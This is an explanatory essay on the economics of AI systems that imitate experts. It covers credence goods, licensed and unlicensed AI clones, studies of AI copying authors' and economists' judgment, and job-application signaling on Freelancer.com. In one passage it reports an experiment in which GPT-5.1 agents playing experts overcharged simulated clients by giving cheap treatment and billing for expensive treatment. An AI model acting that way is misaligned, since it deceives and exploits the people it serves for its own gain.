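# How Cheap AI Imitation of Expert Judgment Changes the Returns to Reputation and Expertise

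## What an expert's fee pays for

In economics, an expert is someone who sells judgment on matters that the buyer understands less well. Cardiologists, tax lawyers, structural engineers and executive coaches are all experts in this sense. Economists have studied this trade since the 1970s, chiefly because buyers have trouble telling good advice from bad. They now have a new reason to study it, because systems built on large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text) write competent memos and reports for very little money and, with enough material from one person, can write in that person's style. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. Circle's more than 1,000 employees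 can try a question on the agent before they bring it to him.

AI copies of an expert's judgment could make experts poorer by giving away what they used to sell, or richer by letting one person serve far more clients. Which happens depends on what clients were buying, and the usual answer, advice, is incomplete.

### The four parts

An expert's fee usually pays for four things. The first is content, the advice itself, such as a diagnosis, a contract clause or a recommendation to sell. The second is assurance that someone accountable will lose money, a licence or future business if the advice is wrong. The third is association with a known name, as when a young company tells investors that a famous scientist advises it. The fourth is information about skill. A patient cannot test a surgeon before the operation, so he pays more for one whose record and training suggest that she is good.

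An expert's name provides both information about skill and the benefit of association with the expert, and the two are easy to confuse. If nobody else would ever learn who gave the advice, the association would be worth nothing, but the client would still care about skill. A client who could measure skill exactly would pay nothing for information about it, though the famous name would still impress his investors.

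Auditing shows that the content of expert work can be separated from the assurance behind it. The accounting firm KPMG set 100 AI agents to review a large company's financial statements while a human team did the same job. KPMG's UK head of audit thought the agents went "deeper" than the people and at times asked better questions (Kobie, 2026, *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*). Human staff still instructed the agents, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work throughout and signed off on the results. Their signature matters because the human auditor is always accountable, whatever tool the firm uses. The UK's audit regulator restated this existing policy when it published guidance on AI tools in March 2026 (Financial Reporting Council, 2026, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*). An AI agent can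 draft the findings, but it holds no professional licence that it could lose.

### Credence goods

Clients would care less about assurance if they could judge the work themselves. Buyers can eventually judge most purchases. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the examples of clothes, which buyers inspect before paying, and wine, which they judge by drinking it. Clients often cannot judge expert services in either way. Economists call these services credence goods, meaning goods whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, so the buyer may be unable to judge the purchase even afterwards. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this category to the older ones in 1973.

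The standard example is a car mechanic who replaces the engine of a car that has broken down. The owner can see that the car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have done as well, and unless he asks for the old parts he may not know whether the mechanic replaced anything. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, sort the possible abuses into undertreatment (a cheap repair where the car needed an expensive one), overtreatment (an expensive repair where a cheap one would do) and overcharging (a cheap repair at the expensive price). Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2017), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, point out the same problem in medicine, where a patient on a drip may be unable to tell a cheap infusion from an expensive one.

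These worries have some basis. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment. The patient had a superficial cavity, which Swiss guidelines say to brush and re-examine after a year (The Journalist's Resource). Buyers who know more seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

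A small model, with numbers from *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), shows what accountability is worth. A client is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and a cure is worth 10 to him. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and cures either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small one. Staying away is worth 1.6 to the client. With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one, so clients with a big problem are never cured. The client foresees this, so the service is worth 5 to him before he pays. Competition pushes the price down to 3, so the client gains 2 on average and the expert gains 1.

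If the expert is liable, she must cure whatever problem a client brings. Her average cost then rises from 2 to 4, and the competitive price rises from 3 to 5. The client gets the full value of 10 and pays 5, so he gains 5, while the expert still gains 1. He is willing to pay 2 more for a liable expert because he ends up 3 better off.

In this model the expert's diagnosis is free and perfectly accurate, but the unregulated market still works badly because sellers can use their knowledge to cheat clients. Erlei and Meub ran the market with AI agents (OpenAI's GPT-5.1) in every role. In one-off dealings, trade mostly broke down unless experts were liable or had instructions to maximise everyone's total payoff. Over 16 rounds, clients came back as prices fell, but experts without those instructions kept cheating. Letting clients recognise individual experts from round to round made little consistent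 difference.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found that markets of human experts and human clients did somewhat better than theory predicts, even without any rules, because some experts were honest at their own expense and some clients trusted them. When the experts were AI agents and nobody was liable, human clients were less willing to buy. Those agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, so the finding about trust may not apply to current ones.

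Clients could also use free AI advice themselves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may face no credence problem at all, and an AI second opinion brings him some way towards that position. But the client cannot check the AI's expertise either, so he still has to decide whether to believe it. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved what consumers got from sellers, while letting consumers diagnose themselves did not. This was a single experiment with tools older than today's AI, but it suggests that information about the seller can help a buyer more than information about his own problem.

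### Skill and name

Returns to expertise are the extra income that comes from being more skilled, and returns to reputation are the extra that comes from being known and trusted, at a given level of skill. If two surgeons have the same success rate but only one is well known, anything more that the well-known one earns is a return to reputation. Some of that extra income is a reputation premium, the part of a price above cost that makes it worthwhile to keep doing careful work.

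In practice skill and reputation reinforce each other, but they are separate. Chen, Jungbauer and Satterthwaite (2025) model reputation in *Strategic Referrals Among Experts* as a record of past success in which old cases gradually count for less. An expert's record improves when she cures a patient or refers him to a colleague who does. An expert who judges her own limits well can therefore earn a strong reputation without being the best at treatment. Demand for her services rises with her own record and falls as the market's average record improves.

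Cheap AI imitation can lower the return to expertise while raising the return to reputation. Suppose that AI helps weak practitioners more than strong ones. The gap in quality between them narrows, so skill earns less extra income. Their work also starts to look alike, so clients who want to be safe rely more on reputation, which then earns more. In a related model by Chen and colleagues, if AI mainly improves experts' work outside their own specialty, they keep cases they should have referred, and overall welfare falls. The model assumes that treatment outcomes become public, which isn't true of a pure credence good, so it fits surgery better than strategy consulting.

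But buyers who get good independent advice about a product may stop paying extra for its maker's name. Erlei cites a randomised trial by Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale on the choice of prescription drugs, in which digital advice mostly displaced the influence of brand and reputation on what people would pay. If AI also fails on the hardest cases, the few people who can handle them will earn more for their skill, while famous names in general will earn less.

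### Four kinds of imitation

AI output can imitate an expert in four ways, and each copies a different mixture of the parts of the fee.

| Kind of imitation | Content | Assurance | Association | Information about skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed clone | Much of it | Only if the expert answers for what it says | Yes, with consent | Yes, from the expert's own record |
| Unlicensed copy under the expert's name | Good or bad | None, though the buyer may assume it | Yes, without consent | Yes, while the buyer believes in it |
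| Unnamed copy of style or decisions | Much of it | None from the expert | None | Little |
| Generic polished work by non-experts | Some | Only the seller's own | None | The look of skill |

A licensed clone is an imitation that the expert has approved and earns money from. Greg Buzek, who runs an advisory firm for retail and hospitality, sells research to large companies, and since January 2026 he has also sold a chatbot version of himself for $30 a month. The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers people to her AI clone when they cannot afford her, so she loses little business to it.

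An unlicensed copy under the expert's name uses the expert's track record and the association with them without permission, as Grammarly's "Expert Review" feature did when it put real writers' names to AI feedback. People buy the copy because of the name, whether the content is excellent or worthless.

An unnamed copy uses an expert's knowledge without her name. The Media Copilot's *Who owns your expertise in the age of AI?* (2026) describes the usual form, in which an AI-generated answer draws on an expert's published work but need not identify her, pay her or represent her view accurately. The start-up Onix is trying to build an alternative in which experts keep some control. Another start-up, Sensay, plans to let companies build AI versions of departing employees that they can consult later. Whether these count as licensed clones depends on whether the employees agree and are paid.

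A novice can ask an AI system for a market analysis and receive a report with the structure and vocabulary of a professional's, though it resembles no particular expert's work. Such reports copy some content, but their larger effect is to make skill harder to judge. Clients have long treated a well-made report as a signal of skill because unskilled people found one harder to produce, which is no longer true now that they can use AI.

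Four more terms describe what a copy does to the original:

- A substitute is a good that people buy less of the other thing because of, as with margarine and butter.
- A complement is a good that makes the other thing more useful, as with ink and printers.
- A deceptive copy is one that the buyer takes for the original.
- An open copy is one that the buyer knows is a copy; economists also say "non-deceptive".

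An AI copy of an expert may be a poor substitute for the expert when people know it is a copy, even if it is a good likeness. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his AI double, but he told The Straits Times, "They actually want to meet me."

### A 1,000-dollar consultation

In an invented example, the owner of a small factory pays a well-regarded employment lawyer 1,000 dollars for advice on dismissing a manager. The lawyer spends four hours on it, three of them writing a memo. Of the fee, 450 dollars pays for content, 250 for assurance, 100 for association (the manager's own lawyer will recognise the name) and 200 for information about skill. This split is illustrative, and a real invoice would not show it.

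If AI then makes the memo free, the fee falls to 550 dollars, but only if the prices of the other parts stay the same, and there are good reasons why they might not.

| Part of the fee (dollars, illustrative) | Before | Content free, the rest unchanged | Lawyer must check the AI memo | Client can no longer see skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assurance | 250 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
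| Association | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Information about skill | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 800 | 350 |

A lawyer who puts her name to a memo that she did not write has to check it. If that takes an hour at her old rate of 250 dollars, she recovers part of the old charge for content as a charge for assurance, and her fee is 800 dollars. In this case, free content complements her accountability. She does worse if clients used to judge her by her memos. Once every lawyer can produce equally polished ones, she may have no way to show that she is better, and her fee drops to 350 dollars. Some owners will decide that the free memo is enough and never call her, so for them it substitutes for the whole service.

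Her income also depends on how many clients she has. At 800 dollars for two hours' work, she earns 400 an hour instead of 250, but with the same number of clients her income falls by a fifth. She would need a quarter more clients to earn what she did before. With twice as many, she would work her old hours and earn 60% more.

Auditing offers a real fee to compare with the invented one. KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, that AI should make the audit cheaper and threatened to go elsewhere. The fee fell 14%, from 416,000 dollars for 2024 to 357,000 for 2025, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The falling price of content doesn't explain the whole cut, because KPMG International also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them. Few clients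 seem to have won the same concession. The Irish Times cites a survey of Europe in which average audit fees rose in every country but one, and Hood (2026), in *Audit*, reported higher fees and fewer clients, with the four largest firms still collecting most of the fees. A large assurance component would explain why fees held up while drafting got cheaper. Other possible explanations are that firms are passing their heavy spending on AI on to clients, or that companies have little bargaining power because they can choose from only a handful of auditors.

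## How closely and how cheaply AI copies an expert

To imitate a particular lawyer, an AI system needs material from her. The quality and cost of the imitation depend on what the builder has and how he uses it.

### Four ways to build an imitation

The simplest way to copy an expert with AI is to name the person in the prompt. The model then relies on text by or about that person in its training data. This costs almost nothing, but it works only for people who have published a good deal. A well-regarded local employment lawyer probably hasn't, so naming her would produce ordinary legal prose.

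A user who has some of the expert's memos can paste them into the prompt as examples, perhaps with a description of how she writes. Researchers call this in-context prompting. The model doesn't change, and the user pays only for the extra text it processes.

Retrieval suits someone with a large archive. Software searches the archive for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the answer can draw on what the lawyer wrote about dismissals during sick leave, for example. The builder needs access to the archive and some engineering, and each question costs a little more to answer. The method should be better at reproducing opinions she has already written down than at guessing her view of something new.

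Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on the expert's own work, usually in pairs of a request and her response. This takes the most material and preparation. Pairs of a summary and a finished text teach the model how she writes, but to teach it what she would decide, the builder needs records of cases with her decisions, which few experts publish.

### Fifty authors

The most detailed test of how closely AI copies an expert comes from literary prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people and AI systems write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The people were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts. They earned 75 dollars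 a passage and had no deadline. The writers and the AI systems received the same twenty excerpts from each author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage, from which they had to write their own version.

In the first condition, three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from those instructions alone. For the second, the researchers bought the e-books of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They excluded the test passages from training.

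Readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, prompting only | 17% to 38%, depending on the model | 45% to 54% |
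| Closer to the author's style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |
| Better written, prompting only | 19% to 43% | 50% to 62% |
| Better written, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |

With prompting alone, the trained writers clearly preferred the human passages. The general readers saw no difference in style and on the whole thought the AI passages were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages for both style and quality. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed the clichés that had put off the trained writers. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

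The quality an imitator needs depends on who is buying. A cheap prompt was enough to satisfy general readers, but trained readers required fine-tuning. General readers also barely agreed with one another about which passage was better, which suggests that many had no firm standard for judging a copy. All three models are now old, and current ones may do better from a prompt alone.

Fine-tuning was cheap too. The human writers would charge about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. Fine-tuning a model and generating that much raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Nearly all of that $81 is the one-off cost of fine-tuning, so a second manuscript in the same style would cost only about $3. These figures use 2025 prices and leave out the steering and editing needed to turn raw text into a publishable book.

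Authors with a small body of work were no safer from AI imitation. Across 30 authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relation between the amount of training text and how often readers preferred the AI. The amount ranged widely, with about twelve times as much text from Orhan Pamuk as from Tony Tulathimutte, who had published two books.

The results varied by author. On style, readers chose the AI in 18% of comparisons for Tulathimutte and 98% for Roxane Gay, and they chose it more often than not for 29 of the 30 authors. Tulathimutte's voice may be unusually hard to copy, but one poor passage could also explain his score, because each author's figure is based on a single AI passage and 72 judgments, 63 of them from general readers. A close likeness didn't guarantee good writing. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro won 94% of comparisons on style but 49% on quality.

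The study compared the AI's imitations of Atwood with human writers' imitations, not with her own writing, because readers might have recognised the original or found it online. The results therefore show that a fine-tuned model can beat a talented young writer at pastiche, but not whether Atwood's readers would accept the model in her place.

### What the writers said

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, revisited the same experiment with 131 general readers and decided each comparison by majority vote. On quality, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted AI and the AI passage in 62.2% of comparisons with fine-tuned AI. These results match the pattern but are not independent evidence for it, because the expert judges were the same people.

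The follow-up also gives the readers' reasons. General readers mostly favored prose that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. The trained writers gave longer reasons and pointed to particular images, verbs and shifts in the narrator's point of view.

A few weeks later, 21 of the 28 writers sat for hour-long interviews, each having first received 15 pairs of passages. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred the AI's passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's passage to a colleague's. One writer was "pretty horrified". Another, who edits school essays and had felt confident about spotting AI prose, found the results frightening. Several began to doubt their own judgment, and one went back to earlier work to look for what in it was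 "mine alone". Others decided that writing is valuable for the thinking it requires, which a finished page doesn't show. Because the researchers picked only pairs that the AI won, the interviews are useful for learning how writers react to losing but provide little evidence of how often they would lose.

Some of the writers expected a name to keep its value because readers want a person behind a book. One thought that writing programmes should now choose students with distinctive styles, because AI is good at established patterns. In effect, they expected returns to fall for competent prose but hold up for known names and unusual voices.

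### From style to judgment

In the fiction study, the events and ideas in each passage came from a summary of the original author's work. Clients pay advisers largely to decide what to say, and copying that judgment is a different task.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) is an early comparison of an AI imitation with the real person. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set that included four of the model's. Experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This was a good likeness for a model that is now very old. But an answer can sound like Dennett and still take a position he would have rejected, so the test measured the model's plausibility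 more than its accuracy about his views.

Economists offer a better record of judgment, because a standing panel of them has voted on policy questions since 2011. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, gave 15 models 885 propositions from that panel and compared the replies with 45,983 votes by 179 economists. Each model had to choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the panel's most common answer most often, 64.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 least often, 45.2%. Individual economists gave it 52.4% of the time.

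Most of the models were thus closer to the consensus than a typical member of the panel was, but this doesn't make them good copies of any member. Suppose ten economists vote on a proposition: five agree, three are uncertain and two disagree. A model that answers "agree" matches the consensus, as only half the panellists do, but it fails to imitate either of the two who disagreed.

Other results in the study also suggest that the models reproduced the profession's average view. Two models gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 39% for two economists. On the most disputed questions, the figures were 61% and 31%, so a client who consults five AI systems will hear less disagreement than he would from five economists. The models also matched the consensus less well on disputed questions, though this is partly a result of the measure, since the most common answer means little when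 a panel splits several ways. The surer an economist was of a vote, the less likely the models were to share it. Gürdal and Torul explain that the most confident panellists tend to hold minority views. If so, a general model is worst at copying the expert who confidently disagrees with her colleagues, whose opinion may be the most worth paying for.

Thirteen of the 15 models were more likely to agree with a Nobel laureate than with an ordinary panellist on the same question, by between 0.7 and 3 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul suspect that prominent economists' views carry extra weight in the training data.

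None of these models was asked to imitate a particular person, but in a separate exercise Claude Sonnet 4.6 played three well-known economists, Daron Acemoglu, John Cochrane and Emmanuel Saez, on all 885 propositions. The imitations differed as one might expect, with the simulated Cochrane and the simulated Saez at least three steps apart on the five-step scale on 24% of the questions. But Gürdal and Torul used the imitations as reference points for placing the models ideologically and didn't check them against the real economists' votes. A proper check would hold back some of a person's past decisions and count how many the imitation predicts, treating whatever it misses as that person's residual judgment.

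### Better than the experts, like none of them

A model can also do an expert's work well without resembling any expert. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments in AI research. In each of eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, the model proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the subject first. These experts had the same coding agent and budget but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

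Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times), but even the low end favours the model. An attempt by the model cost 282 dollars on average, against 9,123 dollars for a human expert, most of which was pay. The 24 people were spread over eight tasks, with at least two on each, and the model was compared with the best attempt by the people assigned to each task.

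The tasks suited the models in one respect, because they came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by about half or slightly more. No human attempted this harder version, so the gap between people and models on it is unknown. The models also produced no truly new ideas in the 540 final submissions that the researchers classified. The human submissions contained none either, but the best humans were better than the models at telling a real improvement from luck.

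Judgment about which research is worth doing may be harder to match. Anthropic built a benchmark, also called TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model picks the proposal it thinks experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, was right 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time. The researchers' first opinions agreed little better than chance, but agreement rose after they had discussed the proposals and the team had kept the judgments they were most sure of. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals.

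An expert can make herself harder to imitate by keeping her files private, but that doesn't protect her from a model that gives better advice than she does. Where experts barely agree with each other, as with the research proposals, a model has no common judgment to match, and clients have more reason to care whose opinion they get.

### Two meetings against unlimited clones

Clones could also change how clients find an expert. A client has time to meet only a few therapists, but software could have the client's clone talk to the clones of thousands. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models this choice. Each person is a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute, such as style of humour or speed of decision. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, everyone else is scattered evenly through it, and the best match is the nearest person. A clone's position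 is the person's true position plus a random error on every attribute.

Online, the searcher is matched with the person whose clone is closest to his own. Offline, he meets a few people at random, sees exactly how well each suits him, and picks the best match.

With a single attribute, the best of m meetings is on average 1/(m + 1) away from a perfect match, so someone who meets enough people can get as close as he likes. Searching over clones can't do this, because the errors in two clones may hide a real difference between the people. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, two people whose clones coincide exactly are still about 0.056 apart on average, so 17 meetings in person beat a search over unlimited clones.

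With enough attributes, two meetings find a closer match than the clone search. In k dimensions, a random person is on average k/(k + 1) away, which is close to 1 when k is large because nearly everyone is then far from the centre. A second meeting shortens the average distance by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)), or roughly 1/(2k). The clone search also improves on a random pick, but Liang proves that its advantage shrinks faster than 1/k, so two meetings do better once k is large enough. In her simulation with 10,000 clones, this happened at about 150 attributes.

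But the margin is tiny. With 150 attributes, one random person is 0.993 away on average and the better of two is 0.990 away, so no method finds a good match. The result also depends on how the model treats error. The ball stays the same size as attributes are added, so people vary less on each one, while the clone's error on each stays fixed. The simulation's error variance of 0.05 is about a seventh of the real variance between people when there is one attribute, but more than seven times the real variance when there are 150, which makes the clone mostly noise. Liang shows that for any fixed number of attributes the match becomes perfect as the error shrinks to nothing, so more accurate clones keep improving the match even when a larger pool of them doesn't.

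The model fits therapists better than tax lawyers because it assumes that a meeting reveals exactly how good a match the other person is. A client may know within an hour whether he can talk to a therapist, but tax advice is a credence good, meaning that he may be unable to judge its quality even after receiving it.

In an extension of the model, AI has more data on some people than on others and so makes more accurate clones of them. The two groups are equally good matches on average, but the search picks someone from the well-documented group more than half the time, and almost always when there are many attributes. If clients come to choose experts this way, a therapist who had published more, or shared more with the platform, would get more clients than an equally suitable therapist who had published or shared less.

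## Polished work as a signal of skill

A novice can have a general AI system write him a polished report without using anyone's archive. Whether clients can still treat such a report as a sign of skill depends more on whether skilled people still produce one more easily than unskilled people do, and less on how easy polished reports have become to produce overall.

### Spence's model

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed why employers might sensibly pay educated workers more even if their education taught them nothing useful. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. The employer can't tell which is which, but he can see how much education each has. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y in money and effort, but costs the more productive workers only y/2 because they find studying easier.

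Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has at least some required level of education and 1 to everyone else. Each worker then chooses between getting exactly that level and getting none. If the level is 1.5, a less productive worker would spend 1.5 to raise his pay by 1, so he gets none, while a more productive worker would spend only 0.75 for the same raise, so she gets the required level. Any required level between 1 and 2 sorts the workers in this way. Below 1, the less productive workers would get educated too, and above 2 nobody would. In this separating outcome, employers can correctly tell the two groups apart by their education, so they have no reason to change what they pay.

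If a new technology cuts everyone's costs tenfold, to y/10 and y/20, a requirement of 1.5 no longer separates the two groups, because a less productive worker can meet it for 0.15. But employers can raise the requirement to a level between 10 and 20, which only the more productive workers will find worth meeting. At a requirement of 15, the technology saves those workers nothing, because meeting it costs them 0.75, the same as reaching 1.5 did before.

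Separation does fail if the signal costs both groups the same. Suppose AI lets both groups produce it at a cost of y/10. The requirement would then have to be above 10 to deter the less productive workers and below 10 to attract the more productive ones, which is impossible. A button that writes a cover letter comes close to this case, because using it takes everyone the same amount of time.

Separation also fails if the signal has a ceiling. Spence's workers could always study for longer, but nobody can tailor a letter any further once it answers every point in the job advert. Suppose the best possible letter counts as a level of 5, and costs are again y/10 and y/20. Less productive workers will spend 0.5 on the best letter to gain 1, and skilled workers will spend 0.25. Both groups then send equally good letters, and employers can't ask for a higher level to separate them. A supervised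 examination that AI can't sit for the candidate would keep the old difference in cost.

When employers can't tell the two groups apart (a pooling outcome), they pay everyone the average. Whether this hurts skilled workers depends on how rare they are. In the cheapest separating outcome, with a requirement just above 1, a skilled worker earns 2 and spends about 0.5 on the signal, which leaves her 1.5. If one worker in ten is skilled, the average is 1.1, so pooling lowers her net pay by 0.4 and raises each unskilled worker's by 0.1. If more than half are skilled, the average exceeds 1.5 and she is better off without the signal. With eight in ten skilled, for example, she earns 1.8 and no longer spends 0.5 to distinguish herself from the few unskilled workers.

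Education in Spence's example is useless in itself, but a good memo is useful to a client. If AI makes a weak lawyer's memos as sound as a strong lawyer's, clients lose nothing when they can't tell the two lawyers apart by their memos. If the memos only look as sound, clients do lose. Because legal advice is a credence good, they may never learn which has happened.

### Proposals on Freelancer.com

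Job applications are a good place to test these ideas because researchers can sometimes see the text, the bid and who got the work. On Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace, employers post small jobs and workers reply with a bid and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. Employers have little time to choose. Galdin says they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*).

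Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals on nine criteria. Five counted double and were specific to the job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood what the employer wanted. A proposal that a worker had more or less copied from another of their own scored zero on these five. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker opening the job post and sending the application.

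Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the average worker spent about a minute and a half writing a proposal. When a worker spent longer than usual, the proposal tended to score higher, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67.

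The employers paid only for the tailoring, though. Galdin and Silbert found that the value they placed on the general criteria, such as good English and a professional tone, was already indistinguishable from zero. These employers wanted evidence that the worker had given their job a minute or two of real attention.

In April 2023 the platform gave paying members above a certain tier a button that writes their proposals. By the spring and summer of 2024, a proposal one standard deviation better was worth $14.85, down 42%. Proposals written with the button scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the button, those that workers had spent longer on scored lower. The score also stopped predicting who would do the job well. Effort still predicted it, but employers could no longer infer effort from the proposal.

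These changes were observed in a real market where nobody randomised who used AI, so other changes in the market could have contributed. But the timing is consistent with AI being a cause, because the value of a good proposal began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell further when the platform added its button.

### The same market without proposals

The platform's records don't measure workers' ability, so they can't show directly whether able workers lost jobs. Galdin and Silbert instead estimated ability using a model like Spence's, in which more able workers need less effort to write a good proposal. They fitted it to what workers and employers did before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without proposals, so that employers had only the bids and a few facts about each worker, such as country and standing on the platform.

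In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without proposals, workers competed mainly on price, which hurt abler workers because they tended to have higher costs. Able and expensive workers did worst, getting 24% fewer jobs, while able and cheap ones got 15% fewer. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower pay offset the lower quality of the workers they hired.

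Before ChatGPT, employers could judge a worker's ability far better from a proposal that took two minutes to write than from everything else they could see about the worker. The correlation between ability and the proposal's score was 0.55, while workers' country, standing and speed of reply explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability.

The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation of something close to a worst case for this one effect of AI. Galdin and Silbert assumed that proposals carried no information at all, but employers in 2024 still paid something for a better one. They also held everything else about the market fixed. If AI improves weak programmers' programming as well as their proposals, hiring one by mistake costs the employer less.

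### Employers turn to past reviews

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform over a shorter period, from January to September 2023. Their data cover more than five million applications for work in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites. They knew which workers had access to the AI button and which applications it had written, but employers did not. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by the overlap between the distinctive words in a letter and those in the job post.

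Nearly two-thirds of the workers with access tried the button, and using it raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Access helped workers less if they were already good at tailoring, and those one standard deviation above average got only about half the usual benefit. In Spence's terms, the button narrowed the difference in signaling cost between workers who were good at tailoring and those who were not.

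Employers noticed the change within a month. Before the launch, a more tailored letter made a callback (a private message from the employer) more likely. That link weakened by 52% afterwards. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT instead. Still, the figures suggest that people who kept writing their own letters lost part of the benefit of tailoring, because employers couldn't tell their letters from the rest. Employers who had hired on the platform before cut the weight they gave tailoring by about half, and those who hadn't cut it by a little over a quarter.

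Employers gave more weight to workers' records instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform computes from the number and quality of past reviews, grew 22% stronger. Galdin and Silbert similarly find that employers valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher as much as a bid $27.96 lower before ChatGPT, and as much as a bid $46.24 lower in 2024.

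This is fairly direct evidence that when good work becomes easy to imitate, the return to reputation can rise while the return to one kind of skill falls. Reputation here means a history of satisfied customers, not fame. The change favours workers who already have that history, and if Galdin and Silbert are right that it reveals little about ability, an able worker with few reviews has lost her best way of standing out.

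Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers completed, or what workers earned. These findings are compatible with the simulated 5% fall in wages because the simulation removed proposals entirely. Cui and colleagues observed the first five months, when tailoring still carried about half its old weight and reviews could replace the other half. Different workers may also have been getting the jobs even though the number completed stayed the same, but Cui and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no estimate of each worker's ability.

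Most workers who used the button sent the AI's draft within a minute, but some improved it first, and the better writers tended to edit for longer. For a given worker, about three more minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, a large increase given that the average chance was 0.44%. Cui and colleagues caution that the editing may not have caused the increase. People probably edit more carefully when they apply for jobs that suit them.

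### Who gets the bigger boost from AI

In Spence's model a signal either sorts people perfectly or doesn't sort them at all. Real letters and reports are noisy, so AI can make them somewhat more or somewhat less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe the quality of a person's pitch, s, as a sum:

s = a + e_n + G·e_g + noise

Here a is the person's effort, e_n is skill, and e_g is how much AI improves that person's pitch. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The evaluator knows whether people had AI but otherwise sees only s, and makes the best estimate of skill he can.

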